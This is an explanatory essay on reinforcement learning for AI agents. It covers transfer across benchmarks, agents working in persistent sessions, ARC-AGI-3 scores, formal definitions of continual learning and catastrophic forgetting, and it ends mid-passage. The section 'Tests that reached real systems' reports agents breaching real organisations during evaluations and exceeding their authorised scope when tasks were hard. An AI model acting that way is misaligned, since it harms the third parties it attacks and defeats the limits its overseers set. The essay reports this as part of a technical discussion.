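The usual method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program scores each attempt. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes using this method to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of these, the agent gets a real software project and a request for a specific change.

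Each attempt begins in a new *container*, an isolated copy of a computer system with the project in a fixed state. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops. A checker then uses tests the agent never sees to determine whether the requested change works. It also checks whether everything that worked before still does. The reward is the share of the requested behaviour that works, or zero if the agent broke anything. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25, and one that meets all 12 but breaks an existing function scores 0.

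The system makes eight attempts at each task in parallel, each in its own identical container, and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Suppose two attempts score 0, four score 0.25 and two score 0.5. The average is 0.25, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0 and 1.4. The learning algorithm then adjusts a small set of weights added to the model to make the text of the two best attempts more likely and the text of the two worst less likely.

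The model learns by comparing the rewards of its eight attempts, so it learns nothing when they are all the same. With an all-or-nothing reward and a 5% chance of success per attempt, that would happen 66% of the time, which is why Mehta and colleagues give partial credit.

### Tasks that nobody can replay

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained the reasoning behind this kind of training, and his doubts about it, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The big laboratories expect that millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach a model general skills, such as making progress on a vague task for weeks despite errors. A model needs vastly more practice than a person to learn the same thing, but the developer pays for that practice once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

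In his reply, Patel tries to explain why agents had improved much more slowly at using ordinary websites and programs than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website or submitted a tax return. He suggests that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run it many times in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all practise buying things on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of shops and email programs, but this still took a lot of human labour when Patel was writing.

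Identical copies of the environment matter because the algorithm learns by comparing attempts. If eight attempts start from the same state and two succeed, something the agent did probably explains why. Someone advising an election campaign gets only one result, months later, and can't rerun the campaign with a different speech. Patel says the same of starting a business or winning a court case.

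Phones are difficult to reset between training episodes. According to *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a full reset takes several minutes, which is too slow for training at scale, and it cannot undo a social media post. The project's developers usually just return the phone to its home screen. They hope that practising among leftover files and irreversible changes will make the agent more robust, though they still did occasional full resets in their first experiments.

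Slow progress on computer use is fairly weak evidence for Patel's explanation, because he mentions other possible causes, including that good training data is scarcer for screens than for text and that video quickly fills a model's context window. He also expects progress to speed up once models can build the imitation programs themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the model as the world's best at computer use, but OpenAI's comparison with its rivals doesn't show how close the model comes to a competent person.

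Patel's larger question is whether skills learned on replayable tasks carry over to tasks that can't be replayed. He considers the question open but doubts that they do, partly because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that a model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones.

### How far the training carries over

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers. In one task, the model had to use the values of four playing cards to write an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, the model navigated city streets using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The model's instructions stated the new rules. Other tests kept the rules the same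 but changed the pictures.

All the models started from the same version, which already had some supervised fine-tuning, and then received the same amount of further training by one method or the other. The table gives success rates in percent, except for the row on directions, which counts correct single steps.

| What changed in the test | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
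|---|---|---|---|
| Value of jacks, queens and kings | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Compass directions replaced by left and right | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Black cards replaced by red ones | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New York replaced by other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance in every case, while further supervised fine-tuning made it worse. But even the better model solved only 15% of the card puzzles under the new rule. A model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning kept applying the old rule even after reinforcement learning. The models were also told about the changes, whereas the van's agent was not told that the bridge had weakened.

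Some of the difference may come from the training examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the supervised fine-tuning data to narrow the gap. It also cites earlier work in which fairly small models reasoned better after learning from another model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

Mehta and colleagues tested their coding agent on six benchmarks that differed from its training tasks to varying degrees.

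| Benchmark | Difference from training | Solved before, % | Solved after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same kind of task | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | Larger changes to the software | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same kind of task, unfamiliar harness | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, access to the internet | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
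| SWE-Marathon | Whole systems built over hours, unfamiliar harness | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The gains on SWE-Marathon suggest that practice on shorter tasks can help with much longer ones, which is relevant to Patel's worry. But the trained model solved five of the 20 tasks, up from one, and each of its scores comes from a single run. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so an independent replication would be useful.

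Before training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. On tasks that only the trained model solved, the model before training had typically forgotten a requirement, broken something or tested its work too narrowly. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and that training taught it how to finish a job. That habit could be useful well beyond coding. In earlier work by the same group, training on office tasks with no software engineering raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

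*CrossEnv* (2026) compares training on tasks that stay within one environment with training on tasks that span several. Models trained on the multi-environment tasks scored higher on each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark, though, reinforcement learning only brought the score back to where it had been before supervised fine-tuning lowered it.

More training doesn't always improve transfer either. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a coding agent's success rate on tasks kept out of its training peaked at 60% to 62% between the 220th and 380th updates, then fell to the mid-to-high 50s by the 500th. An earlier version with different settings still reached 61.4% at the 500th update, so the decline isn't inevitable.

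These studies show that skills can carry over to new software projects, longer tasks, other harnesses and altered rules. They can't show much about elections or court cases because benchmarks and training both need, for practical reasons, an automatic checker and a way to restart the task. The commentary *Coasean economics of agent swarms* argues that efforts to extend reinforcement learning beyond easily checked tasks have had little success so far, and that models show poor judgement even in parts of software engineering.

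### Sessions without a reset

An agent trained with a fresh container for each task faces a distribution shift in its starting state when it works as an assistant for the same person all week. Each task starts with whatever the earlier ones left behind, so the agent's files, notes and mistakes from Monday are still there on Wednesday.

Romain Froger and his co-authors studied this in *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences* (2026), which was under review at the end of that year. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that Froger's team turned two existing benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and *Gaia2* (2026), into sequences of tasks. In Gaia2, an agent uses simulated apps while events such as incoming emails occur. Each of Gaia2's 800 core scenarios originally had its own starting state, so nothing an agent did in one could affect the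 next. In the sequential versions, the conversation, memory, files and results of earlier actions carried over.

Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sessions, though Voss doesn't say by how much. Froger and his co-authors then trained agents on sequences of tasks, so that the agents could learn how an early action affects later tasks. According to Voss, this made the agents more reliable in continuous sessions, including on kinds of task they hadn't been trained on.

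*CRONOS* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which robots that handle objects had to do four tasks in a row in the same scene. Policies trained with and without resets between tasks did about equally well on the first task. On the second, a robot model called OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time when trained without resets and 26% when trained with them. By the fourth, the version trained without resets succeeded nearly twice as often as the other. The pattern was similar for task sequences that had not occurred in training.

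Carrying everything over can sometimes help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares five research agents with and without a reset between tasks. All five tended to progress faster when their earlier work stayed available, mainly because they reached a first valid solution sooner, but their final results were not consistently better.

In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a single reset during long data-analysis sessions improved results on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and worsened them where it had been doing well. Part of that may be chance, since tasks picked for unusually low scores tend to score higher on a second run regardless of what changes. The agents also took fewer steps per request as a session went on, 4.3 fewer on average by the late stages, which gave them fewer chances to notice early errors.

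The harness itself can make an agent perform worse. When a conversation gets too long for the model's input, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. *Continual-ARC* (2026) found that two harnesses did worse as a single conversation grew longer, and attributed this more to compaction than to anything the agents had learned.

Chen (2026) and six co-authors also train on sequences. They apply reinforcement learning across a whole sequence in which a model alternates between solving tasks and updating its notes about the environment. But in *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a model learning to improve a harness did not consistently do better by practising several revisions in a row than by practising one at a time. The gain that Froger and his co-authors found may therefore depend on what carries over from one task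 to the next.

### ARC-AGI-3

The strongest evidence of fast progress in unfamiliar environments comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so the player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people without preparation solved all 135 games.

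An agent's score on each level it completes is (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The best model scored 0.37% in the first published results, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in an April revision of the foundation's paper.

| Model | When, in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness with more memory |
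|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Scores rose slowly at first. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 before the jump to 7.8%. Most of the increase seems to come from understanding more of the games, rather than from modest efficiency gains magnified by squaring the ratio. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

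Astra's two scores come from the same model and the same games, but different harnesses. In the standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which to keep, but its other reasoning doesn't carry over to the next request. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. OpenAI had promoted both features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly five times its official 7.8%, rather than the three times in the title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

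Memory made a larger difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 percentage points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The weights were the same, so the model already had most of the ability it needed but lost track of its own work in the standard harness. Only the standard scores are comparable across the months, and they still rose from under 1% to 62.7% in half a year.

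Some harnesses make a score useless as a test of how a model handles novelty. With a harness that people had written for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with another general-purpose harness. The model's official score is 30.16%.

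It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from general skill and how much from practice on similar games. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's gain to better reasoning, and Astra's play looks like real discovery. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and in its notes it described each game's rules in a compact algebra it had invented.

But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and hasn't explained the gain, so the company may have trained it on similar puzzles. Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, provides some support for this, because Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus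 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on that genre of game, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

Even if the developers trained the models on similar games, the models still had to work out games they hadn't seen. CoinRun measured the same kind of generalisation, but its levels varied much less and its rules stayed the same. The progress is also compatible with Patel's argument, because these games are easy to replay. ARC Prize describes them as deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, so a developer could write thousands of similar ones and run identical copies of each.

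ARC Prize calls Astra's result a milestone but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence, because the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two scores.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July.

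Distribution shift is a possible cause, because an agent that has only practised in sealed containers has never had to tell a simulated target from a real one. But the developers' accounts don't establish this. Anthropic's configuration errors explain how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them.

OpenAI describes the problem as agents exceeding their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. In a new test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Ordinary training could produce this behaviour without any distribution shift, because a reward based only on the final result doesn't penalise an agent for how it got there. The evidence for distribution shift would be stronger if the same agents had stayed within their scope under training conditions and exceeded it only under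 new ones.

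## What continual learning aims at

The language models in these tests, like most of the robots and game programs before them, used frozen weights. Their developers tried to prepare them for anything new by broadening their training. Continual learning instead lets a system keep learning for as long as people use it. Mark Ring posed the problem for reinforcement learning in his 1994 doctoral thesis, but researchers still haven't agreed on one definition.

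### When the best agents never stop

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) calls a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. Applying this definition requires knowing what "learning", "stop" and "best" mean.

Learning is hard to define mathematically. An agent is a rule that turns everything the agent has seen and done so far into a probability for each possible next action. Even an agent that improves with practice follows one unchanging rule, because the rule takes the practice into account. Abel and colleagues therefore choose a set of policies, which they call a *basis*. A *learning rule* picks one member of the basis after each new experience, and learning means switching between members. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights defines a member, and the training algorithm is the learning rule.

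An agent has stopped learning once it behaves exactly like one member of the basis from then on. "Best" means the highest score on a chosen measure, such as average reward per step, among the agents the designer could build. The problem is continual only if all the best agents keep switching between members of the basis forever. Even the weakened bridge is not a continual problem if the measure is long-run average reward, because a van that switches to the road and then stops learning still gets the highest score.

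Whether a problem is continual also depends on the basis. Suppose a kiosk sells either ice cream or umbrellas each day in a town where dry and wet days strictly alternate. If the basis contains only "always ice cream" and "always umbrellas", the best agent switches every night forever, so the problem is continual. If the basis also contains "sell whatever I didn't sell yesterday", the best agent can adopt that policy and stop switching, so the problem is no longer continual, even though the weather and the sales are the same.

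Whether the robot hand that turned a Rubik's cube was still learning also depends on the choice of basis. If the basis is the set of weight settings, it had stopped learning, because its weights were frozen. But its memory changed how it responded as it handled a cube, so it was still learning if the basis is the set of memoryless policies.

Abel and colleagues prove that, outside one special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They argue that this doesn't make the definition empty, because any definition of learning probably needs an arbitrary reference point, and because memory and computing power limit the designer's choice of basis in practice. The practical reason is stronger, but it means that whether a problem calls for continual learning depends partly on the hardware. Abel and colleagues also prove that no procedure can determine, for every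 agent and environment, whether the agent will ever settle.

### Ten mazes that take turns

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a grid world that contains ten MDPs. All ten have the same squares and moves, but their walls and rewards are in different places. At each step, the environment has a 0.001 chance of switching to another MDP, which works out to about one switch every 1,000 steps. The agent sees which square it is on but not which MDP is active.

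One experiment compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Both versions had a 15% chance of exploring at random at each step. One kept a constant step size of 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero and so settled on fixed estimates. Over 250 runs, the version with the constant step size earned more reward on average.

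Abel and colleagues call this result unsurprising, since each MDP has its own optimal policy and an agent that settles on one policy will be wrong after the next switch. The experiment illustrates the definition but doesn't show that real problems meet it. The winning learner had to relearn each maze whenever it returned, but an agent that stored ten policies and recognised each maze by its walls could recover much faster.

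According to lecture slides from McGill University (2026), the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning if the agent sees both the state and which MDP is active. If it sees only the state, it has to keep adapting.

The definition also covers programs that label a stream of objects. If the correct labels never change and some member of the basis gets them all right, the problem isn't continual, whatever order the objects arrive in. It becomes continual if the correct labels keep changing so that no single classifier stays best.

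### Histories instead of states

Unlike the ten mazes, much of what happens in life doesn't recur. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) object that researchers who use MDPs usually assume an agent can return to earlier states as often as it needs to. A reset makes that possible in a game, but nobody who has read a sentence can go back to the state of not having read it.

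Elelimy and colleagues criticise three habits: treating a fixed policy as the goal of learning, judging agents by expected return, and testing them on tasks divided into episodes. These habits reinforce one another, because researchers who want an optimal policy choose a model in which one exists, then a benchmark that lets them find it. An earlier paper with the same title, by Bowling and Elelimy (2025), lists famous results that reflect all three habits, including Bowling's own poker program, DeepStack.

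They propose replacing the MDP with a *history process*. A history is the full list of actions and observations so far, and the environment is a function of that list and the next action:

e(history, action) = the probability of each possible next observation

Every step makes the history longer, so the same history never occurs twice. An MDP is the special case in which only the latest observation and action matter. With two actions and two observations, there are more than a million possible histories of ten steps, so an agent can't learn about each one separately. It has to group them under labels of its own, such as "a customer complained recently", and choose its actions based on those labels, which may miss something that matters.

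In this more general setting, an agent that can't return to a situation can't try different actions there and compare the results, and researchers can't estimate an expected return by running the same policy many times from the same start. Measuring average reward per step doesn't solve this, because if some choices are irreversible, a high average may only mean that the agent was lucky enough to end up somewhere with plenty of reward. The usual proofs that a learner converges on an optimal policy no longer apply, because they rely on repeated visits to the same situations. The remaining guarantees are made in hindsight, such as that the agent did nearly as well as the best fixed policy would have done.

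The history process still has fixed lists of possible actions and observations, so it isn't a fully open world. A van whose only actions are "bridge" and "road" can't board a ferry, but one whose actions are steering and pedal movements might be able to.

### Deviation regret

Elelimy and colleagues judge an agent by asking whether some systematic change to its policy would have helped. They call such a change a *deviation*. It could be "brake earlier" or "follow this one fixed policy throughout". *Deviation regret* is the average benefit the agent missed by not making the change:

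deviation regret = average over all steps t of (expected return from t with the deviation − expected return from t without it)

Both returns are discounted sums over a limited number of future steps, and both start from the history the agent actually has at step t. If the regret tends to zero for every deviation on a chosen list, the agent has adapted well to the situations it got itself into, though these may not be the best situations it could have reached.

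One of the paper's examples has two states, which could be two flats. A month in the good flat is worth 2, a month in the poor flat is worth 1, and a month spent moving in either direction is worth −10. With γ = 0.5, staying in the good flat forever has a return of 4 and staying in the poor one has a return of 2. Suppose a tenant tries the poor flat out of curiosity. Moving back would be worth −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8, so it is now best to stay. The original move would count against the tenant forever in a comparison with the best policy from the beginning, but not in deviation regret, because from then on the tenant is making the best choice available. With γ = 0.95, moving back is worth 28 and staying is worth 20, so a tenant who stays does have deviation regret.

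The agent can't repeat the same month, so it has to estimate what the deviation would have earned. It can do this if it acts partly at random. If it takes an action with probability 0.1 and the deviation would certainly have taken that action, the agent counts the experience ten times. Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value if the agent gives every action at least a minimum probability at every step.

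The proof guarantees the right answer only in the limit, and the estimate can be very noisy before then. The weights multiply from step to step, so with a minimum probability of 0.1, ten steps can have a combined weight of ten billion. The minimum probability also applies to actions such as swerving into traffic, which a real car should never do.

Elelimy and colleagues took a standard simulated swimming task, removed the resets and ran PPO ten times for 50 million steps each. All ten agents learned for a while, but all had failed by 20 million steps. After an agent had failed, switching to the best copy of its network saved earlier in the run would almost always have earned more reward. The falling reward was enough to show that the agent had failed, but the positive deviation regret also showed that its network could represent a better policy.

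Deviation regret can't rank agents, because different agents end up in different situations. Elelimy and colleagues imagine agents that first choose between two doors. One leads to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and the other to endless Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to choose the easy game gets a higher expected return than one that chooses Go, even if the second is much better at learning. Deviation regret doesn't reward that luck, but Elelimy and colleagues accept that leaderboards may still have to use expected return.

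Irreversible mistakes are a more serious problem. A robot that drives off a cliff accumulates no regret at the bottom, because no policy would help there, so its average regret tends to zero. Elelimy and colleagues suggest gradually increasing the number of future steps that count, which gives an agent a reason to leave a bad place if it can. If nothing helps, they consider the agent to be doing its best in the world it is in. That is a reasonable way to measure adaptation, but it makes low deviation regret weak evidence of safety.

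### The big world hypothesis

An agent may have to keep learning even if the rules of its world never change. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent can't store the best action for every situation, so it must approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. Sutton calls it obvious that the world is more complex than any agent, because the world contains many other agents, in Sequoia Capital's interview with both men, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

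For example, a postal worker might serve a city with 10,000 addresses but be able to remember only 100 of them. She spends a month in each of 100 equal districts, then starts again, so the city seems to her to change every month even though it stays the same. If she memorises one district and never updates her memory, she knows the addresses she needs in one month out of 100. If she spends the first three days of each month memorising the new district in place of the old one, she knows them about 90% of the time.

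This may be why the learners in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* did better when they kept adjusting, even though the rules of Go are fixed. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) conclude that a small agent must be good at choosing what to take in, keep and discard. They also criticize the artificial environments researchers use to test this, because the changes in them are unnatural and they don't properly represent a small agent in a big world.

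### When a larger model is enough

If the postal worker could remember all 10,000 addresses, she could learn the city once and stop. In Abel and colleagues' definition, the larger memory adds to the basis a policy that works in every district. The case for continual learning therefore depends on how much of the world matters to the task. A Go program, for example, can ignore everything outside the board.

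*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that large neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared representation of reality. If so, training in rich enough simulated worlds might produce an agent that works in the real world without further learning. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much more frozen models can now handle. But these models took notes as they played, so they still had to adapt to each game through their input.

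Even a larger model can't know what its training data couldn't include. Sutton's examples are what another person is thinking now and how the motors of a particular robot are wearing. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to build the simulators, find where they differed from the road and correct them. He would rather have the agent learn and correct its own simulator. Javed thus accepts that simulation can work, so the dispute is largely about human labour. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in this argument because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

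Other agents also get larger. Doubling a trading program's capacity may not make it better at predicting the market if its rivals have doubled theirs. Javed and Sutton expect their hypothesis to remain true even as computing power grows exponentially.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, look for a version of the hypothesis that holds for agents of any size. Researchers often create a "big world" by limiting the agent, for example by capping its memory. Such caps can be arbitrary, and they rule out the increases in scale that have driven much of the progress in machine learning. Lewandowski and colleagues instead put the agent inside the environment. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own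 colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, including a learning agent, but the agent occupies only a finite patch, so the world is always bigger than the agent.

The agent's goal in this setting is *interactivity*. In practice, Lewandowski and colleagues measure this by how much better the agent predicts its future experience than it would if it stopped learning. The agent has to keep seeking experiences that are new but learnable, so any agent that stops is suboptimal, whatever its size. In their experiments, deep linear networks sustained more interactivity as they grew, while deep nonlinear networks, the kind used in most modern AI, struggled to sustain it.

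But the goal itself rewards continued learning. The result shows that for some goals, no agent is large enough to stop learning. It does not establish whether everyday tasks such as delivering parcels or filing tax returns are among them.

### Four different aims

People often use "continual learning" for several abilities that can occur separately.

| Aim | What the system does in use | Example |
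|---|---|---|
| Generalising without further learning | Applies a fixed policy to situations it hasn't seen | An agent playing new CoinRun levels |
| Adapting to a known family of changes | Works out which familiar variant it is facing | The robot hand inferring the size of its cube |
| Learning continually | Keeps changing its policy | The Q-learner with a constant step size in the ten mazes |
| Open-ended learning | Keeps producing new skills or problems | Biological evolution |

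Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. A language model that works out the rules of a new game within an hour can adapt, but it may not be able to build up skills over a year of work.

Most continual learners react to change only after it has made their performance worse. *Prospective learning* tries to predict the change. Suppose demand at a bakery grows by one loaf a day. A learner that estimates demand with a constant step size of 0.1 ends up ten loaves short every day, because correcting a tenth of that gap only keeps up with the daily growth. A learner that fits a trend to the sales gets the number right, but it bakes too many loaves when the growth stops. Prospective learning therefore needs changes that follow a pattern. It could anticipate wear in a hinge, but it couldn't predict the opening of a ferry from a van's past trips.

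### Open-endedness and its observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces both novel and learnable. These things, which they call artifacts, could be aircraft designs, proofs or successive versions of a game-playing agent. If ℓ(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, the two conditions are:

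- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The novelty condition means that there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. The learnability condition means that seeing more of the past always makes a future artifact easier to predict. A television showing random static soon fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned how the static is distributed has nothing left to learn. If somebody keeps changing the channel arbitrarily, the television fails the learnability condition, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

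Whether a system's output is both surprising and instructive depends on the observer. A student of aerospace engineering might find a series of aircraft designs to be both, but a mouse couldn't learn from them, and an alien who knew far more wouldn't be surprised by them. It also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks, kept gaining surprising abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

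A system can have either open-endedness or continual learning without the other. The Q-learner in the ten mazes never stops learning, but an observer who has seen all ten will eventually find nothing new. Conversely, a well-ordered series of Wikipedia articles learns nothing, but a reader may find it open-ended for a long time, at least until they start to forget the earlier articles.

Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that foundation models trained on fixed data were not open-ended, because an observer able to model that data would eventually stop being surprised. They expected progress from more passive data to level off soon. Developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which models generate their own experience, so the leading models are no longer trained only on fixed data. Whether these models are open-ended remains unclear, since most of their tasks still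 come from people or from programs that people wrote. Hughes and colleagues also warn that open-ended systems are hard to oversee because they are unpredictable by design. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, it is not open-ended for those people.

Lehman and colleagues complain that research on continual learning has paid more attention to forgetting old tasks than to coping with new ones. Forgetting is easier to measure, because a researcher can repeat an old test. The complaint also applies to the ten mazes, which contain nothing new once all of them have appeared. Deviation regret also gives researchers little reason to work on novelty, because a single encounter with something new hardly affects the average, even if that encounter destroys the agent.

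## What goes wrong when ordinary learning algorithms are left running

The Q-learner in the ten mazes keeps a separate estimate for each action in each square, so an update changes only one estimate. Most modern agents use a neural network, where the same weights serve many situations. If such a network never stops training, it tends to lose earlier skills when it trains on something new (*catastrophic forgetting*) and, after long training, to get worse at learning new things (*loss of plasticity*).

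### How one update damages an old skill

A neural network usually learns by *gradient descent*. After each example or small batch, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The calculation does not include examples from earlier tasks.

Suppose the van's software estimates the value of a bridge by adding up one weight for each of its features. The old bridge is wooden and short, and it always holds, so its correct value is 10. The van then moves to a district with a long wooden bridge that always fails, whose correct value is 0. The software's first estimate for this bridge is 5, because the weight for "wooden" is 5 and the weight for "long" is still 0. With a step size of 0.2, the first update subtracts 0.2 × 5 = 1 from each of these two weights.

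| | Wooden | Short | Long | Estimate, old bridge | Estimate, new bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| After one update | 4 | 5 | −1 | 9 | 3 |
| After many updates on the new bridge | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| After many updates on both bridges | 3.3 | 6.7 | −3.3 | 10 | 0 |

By the third row, the estimate for the old bridge has fallen below 8, the value of the road. When the van returns to its old district, it takes the road, although the old bridge is still sound. The same thing happens in large networks. According to *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025), the damage occurs when the new task needs internal representations very different from the old ones.

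The last row shows that one set of weights can suit both bridges. The software finds it by training on stored crossings of the old bridge mixed with new experience, a method called *replay*. Zuffer and colleagues list three drawbacks: the store grows with every new task, training on it takes more computation, and keeping old data may threaten privacy in fields such as healthcare.

Replay can also preserve knowledge that is no longer true, much as old crossings misled the averaging learner. In an experiment in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), two agents adapted poorly to a changed reward because their large stores still contained outdated experience. Emptying the stores made their networks forget about places the agents hadn't revisited.

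### Four ways to park a car

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car on four parking tasks, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. The spaces were perpendicular to the lane in the first task, diagonal at 25° and then 50° in the next two, and parallel in the last. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers measured the car's success rate over 30 episodes of a task.

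The comparison covers three algorithms. PPO learns from data collected by its current policy and then discards it. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) stores up to a million past steps and keeps learning from them. Drama learns a *world model*, which predicts how the environment will respond, and trains a PPO agent on the experience this model generates.

| Algorithm | Runs | Success on the second task during its training | Success on perpendicular parking after the first switch |
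|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 | Rises | Falls drastically |
| Drama | 3 | Rises | Falls drastically |
| SAC | 5 | Rises | Holds until about step 1.25 million, then declines |

Nolle and colleagues also calculated PPO's *backward transfer*, which is the success rate on a task at the end of the whole sequence minus the success rate just after training on that task, averaged over the first three tasks. It was −0.904. Since success rates lie between 0 and 1, PPO must have averaged at least 90% on these tasks just after training on them and less than 10% by the end.

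The delay comes from SAC's store of past steps. At step 1 million, half of the stored steps came from perpendicular parking and half from the 25° task, so SAC was still practising both. New data then began to replace the oldest, and the share from perpendicular parking fell to a quarter by step 1.25 million and to zero by step 1.5 million.

The networks had enough capacity for all four tasks. When the researchers picked a task at random for each episode, with the same total amount of training, all three algorithms reached success rates similar to those of agents trained on one task alone. But training this way requires knowing all the tasks in advance.

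Nolle and colleagues also tried *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) with PPO. EWC estimates how important each weight was to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones:

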